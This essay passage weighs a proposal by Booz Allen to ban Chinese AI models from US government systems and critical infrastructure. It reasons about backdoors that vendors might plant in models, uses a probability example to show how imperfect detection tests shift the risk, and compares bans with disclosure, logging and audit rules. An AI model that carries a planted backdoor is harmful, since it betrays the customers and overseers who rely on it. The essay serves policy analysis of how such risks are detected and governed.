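Booz Allen wants the US government to ban Chinese models from its own systems and from critical infrastructure, although it has no proof that anyone planted the flaws it found. A ban may be justified without such proof, because no test can rule out every backdoor and Chinese law requires companies to assist the state's intelligence work. An American customer would also have little chance of winning damages from a Chinese company or getting an auditor into its offices.

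Giving every vendor the same test doesn't make them equally trustworthy. Suppose an official thinks there is a 1 in 100 chance that vendor A has planted a backdoor and a 1 in 10,000 chance that vendor B has. Both pass a test that catches half of all backdoors and never raises a false alarm. The chances fall to about 1 in 200 and 1 in 20,000, so vendor A is still about 100 times as likely to have planted one.

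However, the official's starting figures determine the result, and nobody has measured them. Country of origin is one clue about who might give a provider orders. It is much weaker evidence about the risk from rogue employees, intruders and dishonest routers, who can attack an American service too. It also doesn't predict accidental flaws well, since Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, had the lowest vulnerability score in Booz Allen's own study.

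Booz Allen proposes to exclude models "that cannot be proven trustworthy and reliable". Applied evenly, that standard would exclude every model, because nobody can yet prove that any model meets it. In some respects a Chinese open-weight model is easier to check than an American closed one, because the customer can run it on an isolated machine, scan its weights and keep the same version for years. A ban based on country of origin would apply equally to this arrangement and to sending requests to a server in Beijing.

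Bans also have commercial effects, which can make the motives behind them harder to judge. Booz Allen, a government contractor, also recommends investment in American models. *China's coding tools gain as Claude Code is flagged* (Stan, 2026) reports that analysts expected tools from ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent to gain users after China's warning about Claude Code. Each government can point to real behaviour by the other side's models or tools, and each has domestic companies that benefit from its warnings.

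The case for banning Chinese models is strongest for military and intelligence systems, where a hostile government has an obvious reason to plant flaws and one missed backdoor could do great harm. For hospitals and online shops, accidental flaws are a far more common problem, and a ban would leave most of them in place. Those customers would gain more from a rule requiring every vendor to disclose its changes, keep logs and admit auditors. Such a rule would also give governments better evidence for deciding which vendors to ban.
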